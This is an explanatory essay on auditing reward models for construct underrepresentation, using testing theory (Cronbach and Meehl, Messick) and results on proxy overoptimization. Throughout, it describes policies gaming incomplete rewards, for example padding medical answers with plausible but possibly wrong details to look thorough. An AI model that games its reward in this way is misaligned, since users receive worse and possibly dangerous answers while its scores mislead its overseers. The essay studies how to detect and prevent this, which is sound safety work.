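# Construct underrepresentation in reward models: how to detect it before optimization exploits it

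## What a reward model measures and how a measurement can fail

A reward model is a model or scoring procedure that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Training then shifts a language model toward responses with higher scores. Developers rely on reward models where no program can check an answer outright, as with medical advice or a summary. The score stands in for something people want from the response, such as its overall quality as a medical answer. In educational and psychological testing, the quality that a score should measure is called a construct.

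In testing theory, construct underrepresentation means that a score covers only part of the construct it is meant to measure. For example, a reward for medical answers might rise with thoroughness and a kind tone but stay the same when a dose is wrong. This matters more for a reward than for most tests, because training strongly optimizes whatever the score measures and may sacrifice the rest. An auditor's job is to find such gaps before a training run exploits them, which takes some machine learning to understand how the score is produced and some testing theory to understand what it would mean for the score to be right.

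### Scores from comparisons

The classic recipe starts from choices. A labeler reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links many such choices to one score per response:

P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that labelers pick A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from an older model of human choice, in which each option has a fixed worth to the chooser plus a random disturbance, and the chooser takes the option with the larger sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution,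 the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, by removing a language model's last layer and having it output a single number instead. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Training then adjusted the model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each pair is −ln σ(gap), so a pair with a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.31 in the right order and 1.31 in the wrong order.

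A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged, so, as Zeng and colleagues note, the data alone never determine a unique reward function. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and an auditor can compare two responses to one prompt much more reliably than responses to different prompts.

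A gap also measures how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is. If 73 of 100 labelers pick A, the fitted gap is about 1, whether B's flaw was a clumsy sentence or a lethal drug dose that the other 27 overlooked.

The formula assumes that people's preferences line up on a single scale. *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on human feedback lists ways this assumption fails: preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, can be circular when the choice is complex, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number. In the InstructGPT project, trained labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement is noise, but some may arise because one labeler noticed a dimension that another ignored, and an auditor cannot distinguish the two from a single fitted score.

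### Scores from a rubric

A newer kind of reward spells its dimensions out. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each medical or science prompt its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, written by a language model that could see a reference answer. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

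Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, phrased so that avoiding the pitfall earns the points. Take an invented rubric for a parent whose three-week-old baby has a fever:

- tells the parent to get medical care now (essential, 1.0)
- states the temperature that counts as a fever (important, 0.7)
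- explains how to take the temperature (optional, 0.3)
- avoids recommending aspirin (pitfall, 0.9)

A response that does everything except state the threshold scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. A blank response scores 0.9 / 2.9, or 0.31, because it gets credit for not recommending aspirin.

The blank response's score of 0.31 depends on the scoring formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives bad behaviors negative weights and awards the points when the response avoids them, which also produces 0.31. *EvoRubrics* (2026) instead adds up the weights of all the criteria that hold, including negative ones, and divides by the largest positive total. Under that rule, the blank response scores 0, and one that only recommends aspirin scores −0.45. Since the same criteria can give a blank response different scores, an auditor needs the formula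 as well as the list of criteria.

Some rubric rewards have no formula to inspect. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked best in their experiments, but nobody can see how much weight the judge gives each criterion. Developers can also omit the rubric and have a judge rate the response directly.

Omissions are easier to see in a written rubric than in a neural network, but the rubric can still be incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish judge failures, where the judge marks a criterion as met and stronger judges disagree, from rubric limitations, where the rubric omits something that matters. On medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority vote of three frontier models on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Using the better judge reduces this disagreement but doesn't supply criteria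 missing from the rubric.

### Two ways to raise the score

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and the version from before optimization the reference policy. The difference between the two is a rough measure of optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the process selects or trains for high reward. Researchers usually measure this difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, expressed in nats. They sample responses from the optimized policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios.

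The simplest way to apply pressure involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy produces n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The standard formula for the resulting divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. At 3.17 nats the selected responses are, on a geometric average, about 24 times as probable as they were before. Each further nat costs nearly three times as many samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went as far as n = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats.

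For years researchers took the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model that can give only two answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most make the better answer certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the n draws are very unlikely to include a repeated response, which is usually true for long free-text answers but not for yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.

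Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy wrote, and E an average over both. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. A larger β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook.

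The exact solution to the objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If response A scores one point higher than response B, a gap that corresponds to 73% of labelers choosing A, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7 with β = 1 and by about 22,000 with β = 0.1. The smaller β turns a modest preference among labelers into a near-certainty in the policy, and it amplifies any error in the gap in the same way.

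The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted much like stopping the run early. They also warn against using KL to compare optimization pressure across methods, since reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n for a similar effect on the reward. KL is still useful within one method, and anyone who kept a copy of the starting model can compute it, even for runs that had no penalty.

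According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL penalty remained the most popular safeguard in training on human feedback as of 2026. It is becoming less common for models that learn to use tools over many steps. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, trained without one. Lambert's explanation is partly that rewards from automatic checks resist over-optimization better than learned reward models do. An auditor cannot rely on that resistance when the reward is learned or based on a rubric.

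### Validity when nothing defines the right answer

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the setup as follows. A "gold" reward encodes what people prefer, but nobody observes it. Developers fit a proxy to a finite number of comparisons, and the policy maximizes the proxy within a KL budget. Psychologists have long had the same problem, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly either.

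Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to validate a test when no outside criterion fully defines the quality it is meant to measure. Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, that correlation shows how well it works. If someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation is not enough, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. The claim needs several kinds of evidence. For example, scores should correlate with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness but not with vocational aims.

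Reward models can predict labelers' choices fairly well, but this doesn't establish that their scores measure how good a response is. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on a group left out, the models predicted the new labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. More labels from the same process cannot establish that the scores measure quality either, because those labels may miss the same aspects of quality that the reward model misses.

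In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a psychologist checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, one of which rested partly on a patient leaning over to straighten a desk blotter. The ratings were no better a sample of rigidity than the test was. When two measures of one construct disagree, the fault may lie in either measure or in the idea of the construct, and the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which.

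A measure can become more trusted than the judgments first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. But that trust also depended on steady melting points, near-linear readings against gas pressure and, eventually, a physical theory of heat. A reward model that contradicts careful experts would need comparable support before anyone trusted it over them.

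Four decades later, Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, unified validity theory by defining validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the ways people interpret scores and act on them. Validity in this sense is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. Measurement scholars still disagree about how much the term should cover. On Messick's definition, the question "is this reward model valid?" is incomplete unless it specifies how the scores will be interpreted or used. The same reward model may be good enough to choose between two drafts and unfit to steer a long training run. Validity is also a matter of degree, as the textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* stresses, and the evidence for it builds up over time.

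AI researchers have recently taken up this tradition. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to benchmarks, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges. A reward is a harder case than a benchmark because training acts on every score.

### Too narrow and too broad

Messick names two major threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment is too narrow and leaves out important dimensions of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when an assessment is too broad, so some of the systematic differences between scores come from something outside the construct. Messick holds that every assessment has both problems. A reward model can easily have both at once, for example when its scores depend on how long an answer is but not on whether its claims are true.

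Irrelevant variance can make a score too low or too high. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a science test demands so much reading that poor readers fail questions whose science they know. A reward has the same defect if it gives a correct medical answer a lower score for being terse or written in plain, unidiomatic English. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high. Messick's examples are clues in the format of a question and a reading passage that some pupils already know well. Similarly, a wrong answer can earn a high reward because of its headings, bullet points and confident tone. Irrelevant easiness deserves most of an auditor's attention because training will find it faster than any pupil could. Irrelevant difficulty does less obvious damage by teaching the policy to avoid good answers of a certain kind.

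Deciding what counts as irrelevant is, in Messick's words, "a tricky and contentious issue." Skill at explaining mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power," the broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a standard. Length raises the same problem for reward models. A longer medical answer may cover more of what the patient needs, or it may just be longer. No experiment can show that a reward model's response to length is a flaw until someone has written down what the reward should measure.

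Auditors also detect the two threats differently. To find an irrelevant influence, they vary a feature, such as formatting, and check whether the score changes. To find an omitted dimension, they must first suspect that it is missing, then build responses that differ on it and see that the score stays the same when it should change.

### Six kinds of evidence

Messick divides the evidence for validity into six aspects. Each one turns into a question about a reward model.

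| Aspect | What it concerns | Question for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Relevant and representative coverage of the construct | Do the labels or criteria cover every important part of response quality? |
| Substantive | Whether the expected processes really produce the scores | Does the score react to what makes a response good, for instance by falling when a fact becomes false? |
| Structural | Whether the scoring mirrors the structure of the construct | Can points for style buy back a dangerous error, and should they? |
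| Generalizability | Whether scores keep their meaning across groups, settings and tasks | Does the score hold up on new prompts, for other users, and on responses from a policy trained against it? |
| External | Expected relations with other measures | Does the score agree with independent measures of quality and stay apart from measures of length or flattery? |
| Consequential | Effects of using the scores | What happens to users of a model trained on this reward, and does any harm trace back to a flaw in the score? |

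Messick asks for a compelling argument that the available evidence justifies the use, with a defense of whatever is missing. He does not insist on every form of evidence in every case, since some may be impossible to get. Under this standard, an auditor cannot take the common shortcut of reporting accuracy on held-out comparisons without mentioning the other questions.

### Where the comparison with testing holds and where it strains

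Messick's account of test validity extends fairly naturally to reward models. He uses "score" for any summary of consistent performance and explicitly includes attributes of objects, such as the quality of artistic products. Essay exams and portfolios, where a grader applies written criteria to a piece of work, closely resemble a rubric reward.

A test score usually describes a person. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a postulated attribute of people, and an essay matters to the examiner mainly as evidence about the student who wrote it. A reward model scores the response itself, which is what people want to be good, so it doesn't require the uncertain inference from the work to the ability behind it. But it also lacks the stable population of examinees on which test statistics rest. The responses in an audit form a fixed set, the audit distribution. After training against the reward,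 a policy writes responses from a different distribution, the policy-induced distribution, and a correlation measured on the audit set may not hold there.

The comparison with a school exam is weakest in how scores affect the examinee. A pupil sits an exam a few times and may get some coaching, whereas a policy is changed repeatedly in response to its scores. One public training run that Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* went through about a million graded responses, and no school exam has had to withstand a single candidate getting marks on that many answers.

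Auditing a reward model is in one respect easier than examining a pupil, who remembers the last version of a question and gets tired. If the model's weights are fixed, scoring one response doesn't affect how it scores the next. An auditor can therefore change one fact in a response, score it again, and repeat this across thousands of responses for little money. This lets the auditor test directly by experiment questions that psychologists could study only through correlations.

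Validity in Messick's sense attaches to a use of a score, and a reward model's score is used for optimization. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, chose the term "reward model" because these models serve as targets for optimization rather than as accurate representations of human values. One could argue that such a model need not measure anything, and that a crude score would do if it yielded excellent policies. This argument has some merit, but using the score for optimization still requires evidence that raising it, by a given method and to a given level, makes responses better on the construct people care about.

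## How optimization turns an omission into harm

A reward model that omits a dimension of quality can pass its tests because that dimension usually rises and falls with the measured ones in ordinary responses. Training changes the responses, and the policy can learn to raise the measured dimensions at the expense of the missing one, so the reward goes up while quality goes down.

### Why testing misses the omission

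Suppose the quality of a medical answer is the sum of its thoroughness, a, and its factual accuracy, b. The reward measures thoroughness perfectly and accuracy not at all. In ordinary responses, a and b are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them). Both have a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.6, because a careful writer tends to do well on both. The reward's correlation with true quality is then

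(1 + 0.6) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6) = 0.894

If two jointly normal measures correlate at ρ, they rank a random pair of responses the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. At ρ = 0.894, they agree on about 85% of pairs. An auditor would have little reason to worry about that figure, which is well above the InstructGPT reward models' agreement with new labelers. Real labels, however, contain noise that this example leaves out.

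The 85% is an average over two kinds of pairs. Putting 0.6 into the same formula shows that in about 70.5% of pairs, the more thorough response is also the more accurate one. The reward ranks all of these correctly, as a complete reward would, so testing on them cannot reveal the omission. In the other 29.5%, one response is more thorough and the other more accurate. The leads in thoroughness and accuracy are equally likely to be the larger, so the reward picks the better response only half the time. In a test of 1,000 random pairs, it would make about 148 errors, all among the roughly 295 pairs where the two qualities conflict.

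An auditor could easily mistake those errors for noise. Suppose a second reward measures a + b but adds random noise with a variance of 0.8. Its correlation with quality is also 0.894, so it also ranks 85% of pairs correctly. But its errors fall on both kinds of pairs, so an auditor looking for omissions builds pairs where the dimensions conflict.

Mild selection doesn't expose the omission either. In ordinary responses, each extra unit of a comes with 0.6 units of b on average, so quality rises by 1.6. Best-of-16 sampling on this reward improves quality by about 2.8, compared with 3.2 for a perfect reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves more generally that if the goal and the proxy's error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising the goal. But the correlation between proxy and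 goal among the selected items falls toward zero. In the example, it drops from 0.89 to 0.56 among responses with a above 2, roughly the top 2%. A reward can therefore correlate weakly with quality among high-scoring responses even while selecting on it still improves quality.

### What changes under a fixed budget

Selection can only choose among responses that the reference policy already writes. Training can change how the policy spends its effort. Suppose now that each response has ten units of effort to spend, such as words and reasoning steps, with a units going to thoroughness and b to accuracy. Returns diminish on both:

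quality = √a + √b, where a + b = 10

The reward is still only the thoroughness term, √a.

| Effort on thoroughness | Effort on accuracy | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from an even split to all thoroughness raises the reward from 2.24 to 3.16 and lowers quality from 4.47 to 3.16. The first two units moved raise the reward by 18% and lower quality by only 2%, but the last unit raises the reward by 0.16 and lowers quality by 0.84. The noisy reward from the previous test is also 85% accurate, but training on it would not cause this loss. As long as the policy can't influence the noise, that reward is highest at the even split.

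Two dimensions can correlate positively and still trade off, because ordinary responses differ in total effort. If one writer spends 4 units of effort and another spends 16, and both split them evenly between thoroughness and accuracy, the second does better on both. Yet for either writer, one more unit spent on thoroughness leaves one less for accuracy. The audit set mostly reflects the differences between writers, whereas training against the reward exploits the trade-off each writer faces.

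The economists Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that when an employment contract ties pay to some of a worker's tasks, effort moves away from the tasks that are hard to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts this result to AI systems and proves that a policy with a fixed effort budget puts too little effort into the dimensions its evaluation misses. In the paper's model, the policy can still give those dimensions some weight, equal to (1 − λ) times their true value, where λ measures how far the evaluation drives the policy's behavior. When λ is one half, the policy in the example spends eight units on thoroughness and two on accuracy, for a quality of 4.24.

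Training may also make the policy more capable, which can hide the problem. If the budget doubles to 20 and all of it goes to thoroughness, quality is √20, or 4.47, the same as the even split gave before. An auditor who tracked only overall quality would see no change, even though the policy had stopped putting any effort into accuracy.

### How far quality can fall

In the example, quality falls by 29% and can fall no further. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) examines when the loss has no limit. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A robot receives a proxy reward that depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of them. A cost function that rises with every attribute limits which combinations are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot moves through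 feasible states to raise the proxy until it reaches its maximum, or indefinitely if it has none.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement quality, the optimum has about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, so utility is 14.1. In the paper's simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. This happens whichever two attributes the reward covers.

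The first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose one were above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on a measured attribute and raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. For every level of utility, the states that satisfy the cost constraint and provide at least that much utility must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction either violates the constraint or lowers utility below that level. Under some technical conditions, diminishing returns are sufficient for this, meaning that the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks toward zero as each attribute grows. Under compactness, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below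 any given level, provided that the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee fails without compactness.

The proviso about the floor matters a great deal, as an example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. Utility is x + y, the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, both attributes have a floor of 0, and the proxy is x alone. Optimization ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0. Starting from (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, so even complete optimization of the incomplete proxy helps. But if the floor for y were −10, utility would end near −5.7 from either starting point. Likewise, the harm from omitting a dimension from a reward model depends partly on how bad that dimension can get. Omitting dosage accuracy is more dangerous than omitting prose style, because a wrong drug dose can kill the patient, while clumsy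 prose usually does limited harm.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although optimization can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor at the start and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing. In the effort example, every policy that spends all ten units, with some on each dimension, meets this condition, so full optimization would make it worse. Optimizing the incomplete reward can still improve a poor policy. One that spends two units on each dimension and wastes the other six does not meet the condition, and full optimization would raise its quality from 2.83 to 3.16.

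These theorems describe the limit of optimization, not how soon the harm begins, and a real training run stops long before any limit. They also concern rewards that ignore an attribute completely, whereas a learned reward may give it too little weight. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute but get the trade-offs wrong. They show that at least one such proxy leads to the worst point on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. A restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might therefore sacrifice satisfaction completely. This proves only that such harmful proxies exist, and the damage depends on the shape of the feasible set. In the effort example, a reward of 3√a + √b gives accuracy a third of its proper relative weight.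 The optimal split is nine to one, with a quality of 4.00, so even this reduced weight on accuracy prevents most of the loss.

### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two ways to prevent the loss. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed while the robot optimizes the rest. If the proxy equals true utility when those attributes stay at their current values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is difficult to do because there are many omitted attributes and nobody has listed them. A KL penalty is at best a crude substitute, since the policy can still become less accurate.

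The other remedy is to update the proxy during optimization. At regular intervals, the person checks the current state and either supplies a new proxy or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees no improvement, because the robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one. The safest choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps raise the proxy, and by no more than necessary. The person then includes in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where an extra unit of resources currently adds the most utility. Near the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases the person's true utility.

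The effort example shows why the right proxy changes during training. Suppose a policy spends two units of effort on thoroughness and eight on accuracy, for a quality of 4.24. Extra effort initially adds twice as much quality when spent on thoroughness as on accuracy, so rewarding thoroughness alone improves quality until the split is even. After that, the same reward lowers quality, to 3.16 if training shifts all the effort to thoroughness. Auditors look for this rise and fall in a trial optimization.

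Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. If the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and everything else stays fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state. Neth points out that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, which the designers could not do in the first place. Neth's more modest alternative is to stop when true utility starts to fall and then build a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that is hard to observe if the harm is delayed or involves something nobody measures. For reward models, stopping early therefore helps only if the developer has a measure of quality that includes what the reward omits.

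### When an omission stays harmless

Omitting a dimension from a reward model does no damage if the measured dimension can be improved without worsening the omitted one. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks substitutes when effort on one makes the other harder, and complements when it makes the other easier. Looking up a treatment guideline can make a medical answer more thorough and also correct a wrong dose, so thoroughness and accuracy are complements in this case. Padding the answer with plausible details from memory also makes it look more thorough, but each added detail could be wrong. A reward for thoroughness doesn't distinguish between the two methods, and padding is probably easier to learn.

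The missing dimension may also rise with the measured ones because the same effort produces both. Wang and Huang note that unmeasured dimensions can "free-ride" on effort spent on measured ones. If the link is imperfect, this reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. The 0.6 correlation in the first example can't establish that such a link exists, because it may come entirely from differences in total effort. An auditor could get better evidence by asking the policy for more thorough answers of the same length and checking whether their accuracy rises or falls.

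Some omissions are too small to reverse any of the policy's choices. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. If the reward leaves out one room, it never scores a truly worse combination above a better one. If it leaves out the bedroom and the kitchen, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both of those rooms. Whether an omission reverses a choice depends on how much the omitted part is worth compared with the differences that the reward does measure.

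Weak optimization can also keep an omission harmless, as best-of-16 did above. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy may carry about the true goal, some proxy within that limit beats the best uninformed policy at some positive level of optimization pressure. Under stronger assumptions, they show that a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe by optimizing an imperfect proxy. The law guarantees that a safe level of pressure exists for some proxy, but it gives no method for finding that level for a given reward model.

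The safe range also depends on how often the reward makes extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if such errors are very rare, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high utility. If they are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the starting model. The reward models tested in the paper looked consistent with the safer case. This offers limited reassurance about omissions because earlier results of this kind assume that the error is independent of the goal, as Majka and El-Mhamdi note. That assumption fails under a fixed budget, where the reward overrates a response because its accuracy has fallen.

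The harm from an omission also depends on the starting policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze training in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact updates. If a reward is wrong only about responses that the starting policy almost never writes, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. The highest starting probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A reward that omits accuracy is therefore more dangerous if the starting policy already writes some thorough answers with wrong doses, and an auditor can check for those before training begins.

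## Stating the target and checking that the labels contain it

An audit starts with a written statement of what the reward should measure, for which users and prompts, and for what use. Without one, an auditor can't tell an omission from a deliberate choice. For a model that answers health questions, the statement might read:

*The reward ranks responses to the same health question by how well each would serve the person who asked, if that person acted on it. The users are adults without medical training who write in English. The score will train a model by reinforcement learning.*

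The phrase "if that person acted on it" makes a wrong dose count against an answer, even one that is pleasant to read. Naming the users excludes clinicians, who might prefer a terse answer full of technical terms. The last sentence requires the score to withstand training.

### A blueprint for a medical reward

Test makers turn such a statement into a blueprint, a table with the dimensions they want to measure down one side and the content areas across the top. Each cell gives the intended share of the marks. A biology exam might give 10% of its marks to recalling facts about genetics and 15% to interpreting genetics experiments. The blueprint keeps the writers from filling the exam with whatever questions are easiest to write.

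Messick recommends setting the boundaries of a construct by studying the job, the task or the curriculum. The test's tasks must also represent the whole domain in proportion to their importance, which depends on what people do in it and what distinguishes experts from others. For the medical reward, this means reading real questions, watching clinicians answer them and collecting answers that led to harm. Questions about overdoses may be rare, but they deserve more weight than their frequency suggests because a poor answer can be fatal.

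In the invented blueprint below, the numbers are percentages of the total weight. The reward has two components. P is a preference model fitted to comparisons by labelers without medical training. R is a rubric reward. Clinicians wrote its criteria, which cover only questions about medicines and new symptoms.

| Dimension | Medicines | New symptoms | Long-term conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets facts and doses right | 12 (R) | 6 (R) | 6 (none) |
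| Sends the person to the right level of care | 3 (none) | 12 (R) | 2 (none) |
| Covers what the person needs to know | 6 (P, R) | 4 (P, R) | 4 (P) |
| Asks for missing facts that would change the advice | 5 (none) | 6 (none) | 1 (none) |
| Expresses the right degree of certainty | 2 (none) | 4 (R) | 2 (none) |
| Is clear to a reader without medical training | 2 (P) | 2 (P) | 3 (P) |
| Avoids recommending anything dangerous for this person | 10 (R) | 6 (none) | 2 (none) |

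The cells that no component covers add up to 35% of the intended weight. Neither component rewards asking for missing facts, and on long-term conditions the reward covers only 7 of 20 points. These figures don't measure the expected damage, which also depends on how bad each dimension can get, so an auditor should worry more about the 6 points for dangerous recommendations about new symptoms than their size suggests.

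The last row concerns something a response should avoid. If a reward only gives points for things to include, adding a dangerous suggestion doesn't lower the score, and a policy can keep adding material to gain points. HealthBench, a medical test set from OpenAI with grading criteria written by physicians, uses weights from −10 to +10 (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*), so a response can lose points for harmful content.

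A letter in a cell records only what the developer intended. Tests of the finished reward model show whether its score responds to that dimension, but an auditor can find many gaps earlier by checking the labels.

### Who decides what is relevant

Suppose the preference model gives higher scores to answers with headings. The developer might say the headings add clarity, while a critic might call them decoration. Messick's mathematics example raises the same question about skill at explaining, which the teachers' 1989 standards counted as part of the construct. Messick thinks the answer depends on how compelling the evidence and arguments are that the skill belongs to the construct, rather than merely being a rival explanation for the scores.

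Whether a quality belongs in the target also depends on how the score will be used. Heavy reading demands contaminate a science test, but they are legitimate if the test only has to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and knowledge. Likewise, plain language is a contaminant in a score that flags factual errors for a medical editor, but it belongs in a reward for answers to the public, because a patient who misreads the dose may take the wrong one.

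Developers sometimes adjust a reward for reasons unrelated to quality, for example by subtracting points for length to reduce computing costs. Messick discusses similar adjustments to test scores for social purposes and insists on keeping them separate from the measurement. A blueprint should therefore list the length penalty as a policy choice, outside the table.

Physicians consulted to settle a medical dispute may also disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether responses met HealthBench criteria, and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They split on 28.0% when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty barely changed the rate, which was 13.4%. An auditor who consults physicians should therefore supply the patient's age, weight and current medicines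 where they matter.

That would remove only some of the disagreement, since the kind of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation. About 94% of cases had only two graders, and no physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate differences of opinion from one physician's inconsistency. The physicians also applied criteria they were given, which is easier than deciding which criteria to include.

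Users know whether they can follow an answer, but their stated priorities are a poor guide to how heavily to weight specific features. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The stated priorities tracked the attributes people perceived in responses but gave little information about the concrete features their ratings rewarded, so a developer can't infer how much to reward headings from a user's statement that clarity matters. Written feedback was more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight.

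The developer can also settle disputes in advance with a behavior specification, a document that describes how its models should respond. It serves the same purpose as the mathematics teachers' standards. In an audit, the specification should usually take precedence, because otherwise the developer could see the results and then claim that any flaw was intended. But a specification can also leave out something important, so experts should check whether it omits any dangers, and users should check whether it allows answers they can't understand. The blueprint should record who made each decision and why.

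### Labels that contain no judgment of the dimension

With a blueprint, the auditor can trace each row through the steps of building the reward model. A row can be lost at the first step, labeling. A labeler without medical training who compares two answers may not notice that one gives ten times the correct dose, and the resulting label doesn't show whether the labeler checked the dose.

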